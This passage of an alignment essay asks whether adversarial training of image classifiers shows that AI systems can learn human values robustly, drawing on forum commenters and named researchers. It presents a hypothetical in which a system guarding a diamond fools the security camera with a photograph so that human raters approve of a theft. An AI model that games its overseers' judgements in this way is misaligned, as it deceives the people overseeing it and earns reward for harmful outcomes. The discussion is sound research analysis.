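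The analogy is more useful as a warning than as reassurance. Vision researchers have a fixed set of classes, labels that are easy to obtain and a precise limit on the attacker. If robust learning fails even with these advantages, it will probably be harder without them, whereas any success in vision may depend on them.

### Attacks without a budget and labels without a judge

A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues that adversarial training treats symptoms. In the commenter's view, ordinary networks rely too much on fine detail and answer confidently even when the detail and the overall shape point to different classes. Adversarial training may teach a network to discount particular details without teaching it to handle conflicting evidence.

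Another commenter replied that networks rely less on texture as they grow. When shape and texture conflict, one very large vision transformer goes by shape 87% of the time, compared with 96% for people. Others in the discussion questioned whether size alone explained this, since developers had also been trying to correct the bias towards texture. The figure is weak evidence of robustness in any case. The commenter who defended large networks accepted that they still have adversarial images, and Feather and colleagues found that networks trained to prefer shape still had unrecognisable metamers.

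The first comment also points out that adversarial training requires specifying what the attacker may do. For images, the attacker may make any change within ε. For an AI system that searches for plans, the "attacker" is the system's own search, which may consider any action. The developer can't train against the worst case without a way to describe that range of actions.

Labelling altered plans is a further difficulty. Adversarial training can reuse a photograph's label because tiny changes to pixels rarely turn a dog into a cat. Plans have no comparable measure of which changes are small enough to keep the label. Moving a decimal point in a prescription barely changes how a treatment plan looks but could kill the patient. A developer could ask people to judge each altered plan, but this would be slow and expensive, and the comment cites Gaziv and colleagues as evidence that people can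 be misled too. Davis sees the same experiment as hopeful because it shows robust models responding to what people see. But it also shows that a search can find ways to change people's judgements, which makes those judgements less reliable as labels.

People are also much better at judging faces than at judging outcomes. If everyone who looks at a generated picture sees a normal face, the generator has succeeded, but a plan can look good to everyone and still be harmful. For example, a system that has to keep a diamond safe could let a thief take it and put a photograph of it in front of the security camera. A person who sees only the camera's picture would approve of this as readily as of real protection, so training on that person's approval would reward both. Mistakes in the two cases also have different consequences, since a generated face with green skin does no damage and helps the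 developer improve the generator, while a single serious mistake by a very powerful system might be impossible to undo.

These objections mostly assume that the system looks for whatever plan its learned score rates highest, which it may not do. A student who wants to learn physics doesn't look for ways to be fooled into thinking she has, because being fooled would leave her ignorant. An AI system that cared about people's welfare would have the same reason to avoid plans likely to corrupt its own judgement. Its concept of welfare would then have to be good enough to guide ordinary decisions, but not to withstand a deliberate attack. This is a serious reply to Soares, but it assumes that training has already given the system roughly the right goal and that the system can tell which plans would mislead it.

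### Which premises images can test

Image experiments can test whether a network learns a complicated concept from examples without leaving out an obvious part, and Grace is right that networks can do this for faces. They can also test whether what the network learned holds up under a search for adversarial images, how much that depends on training, and how much ordinary accuracy is lost by making the network robust. These tests are relevant to the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano because both made claims about machine learning in general.

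Pictures make it harder to test whether findings about objects also apply to values, because people's answers serve as the standard. To study what happens when people's judgements are unreliable, researchers would need a task that people often get wrong but where the truth can be checked later. They could train a network on people's answers, then search for cases that both the network and people rate highly but that turn out badly.

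Even that experiment would test only whether a system has the right concept. As *Ironing Out the Squiggles* acknowledges, having a concept of the right thing may not be enough to make a system do it. An image classifier has no plans, so studying one can't show whether a more capable system that understood what people value would act on that understanding.
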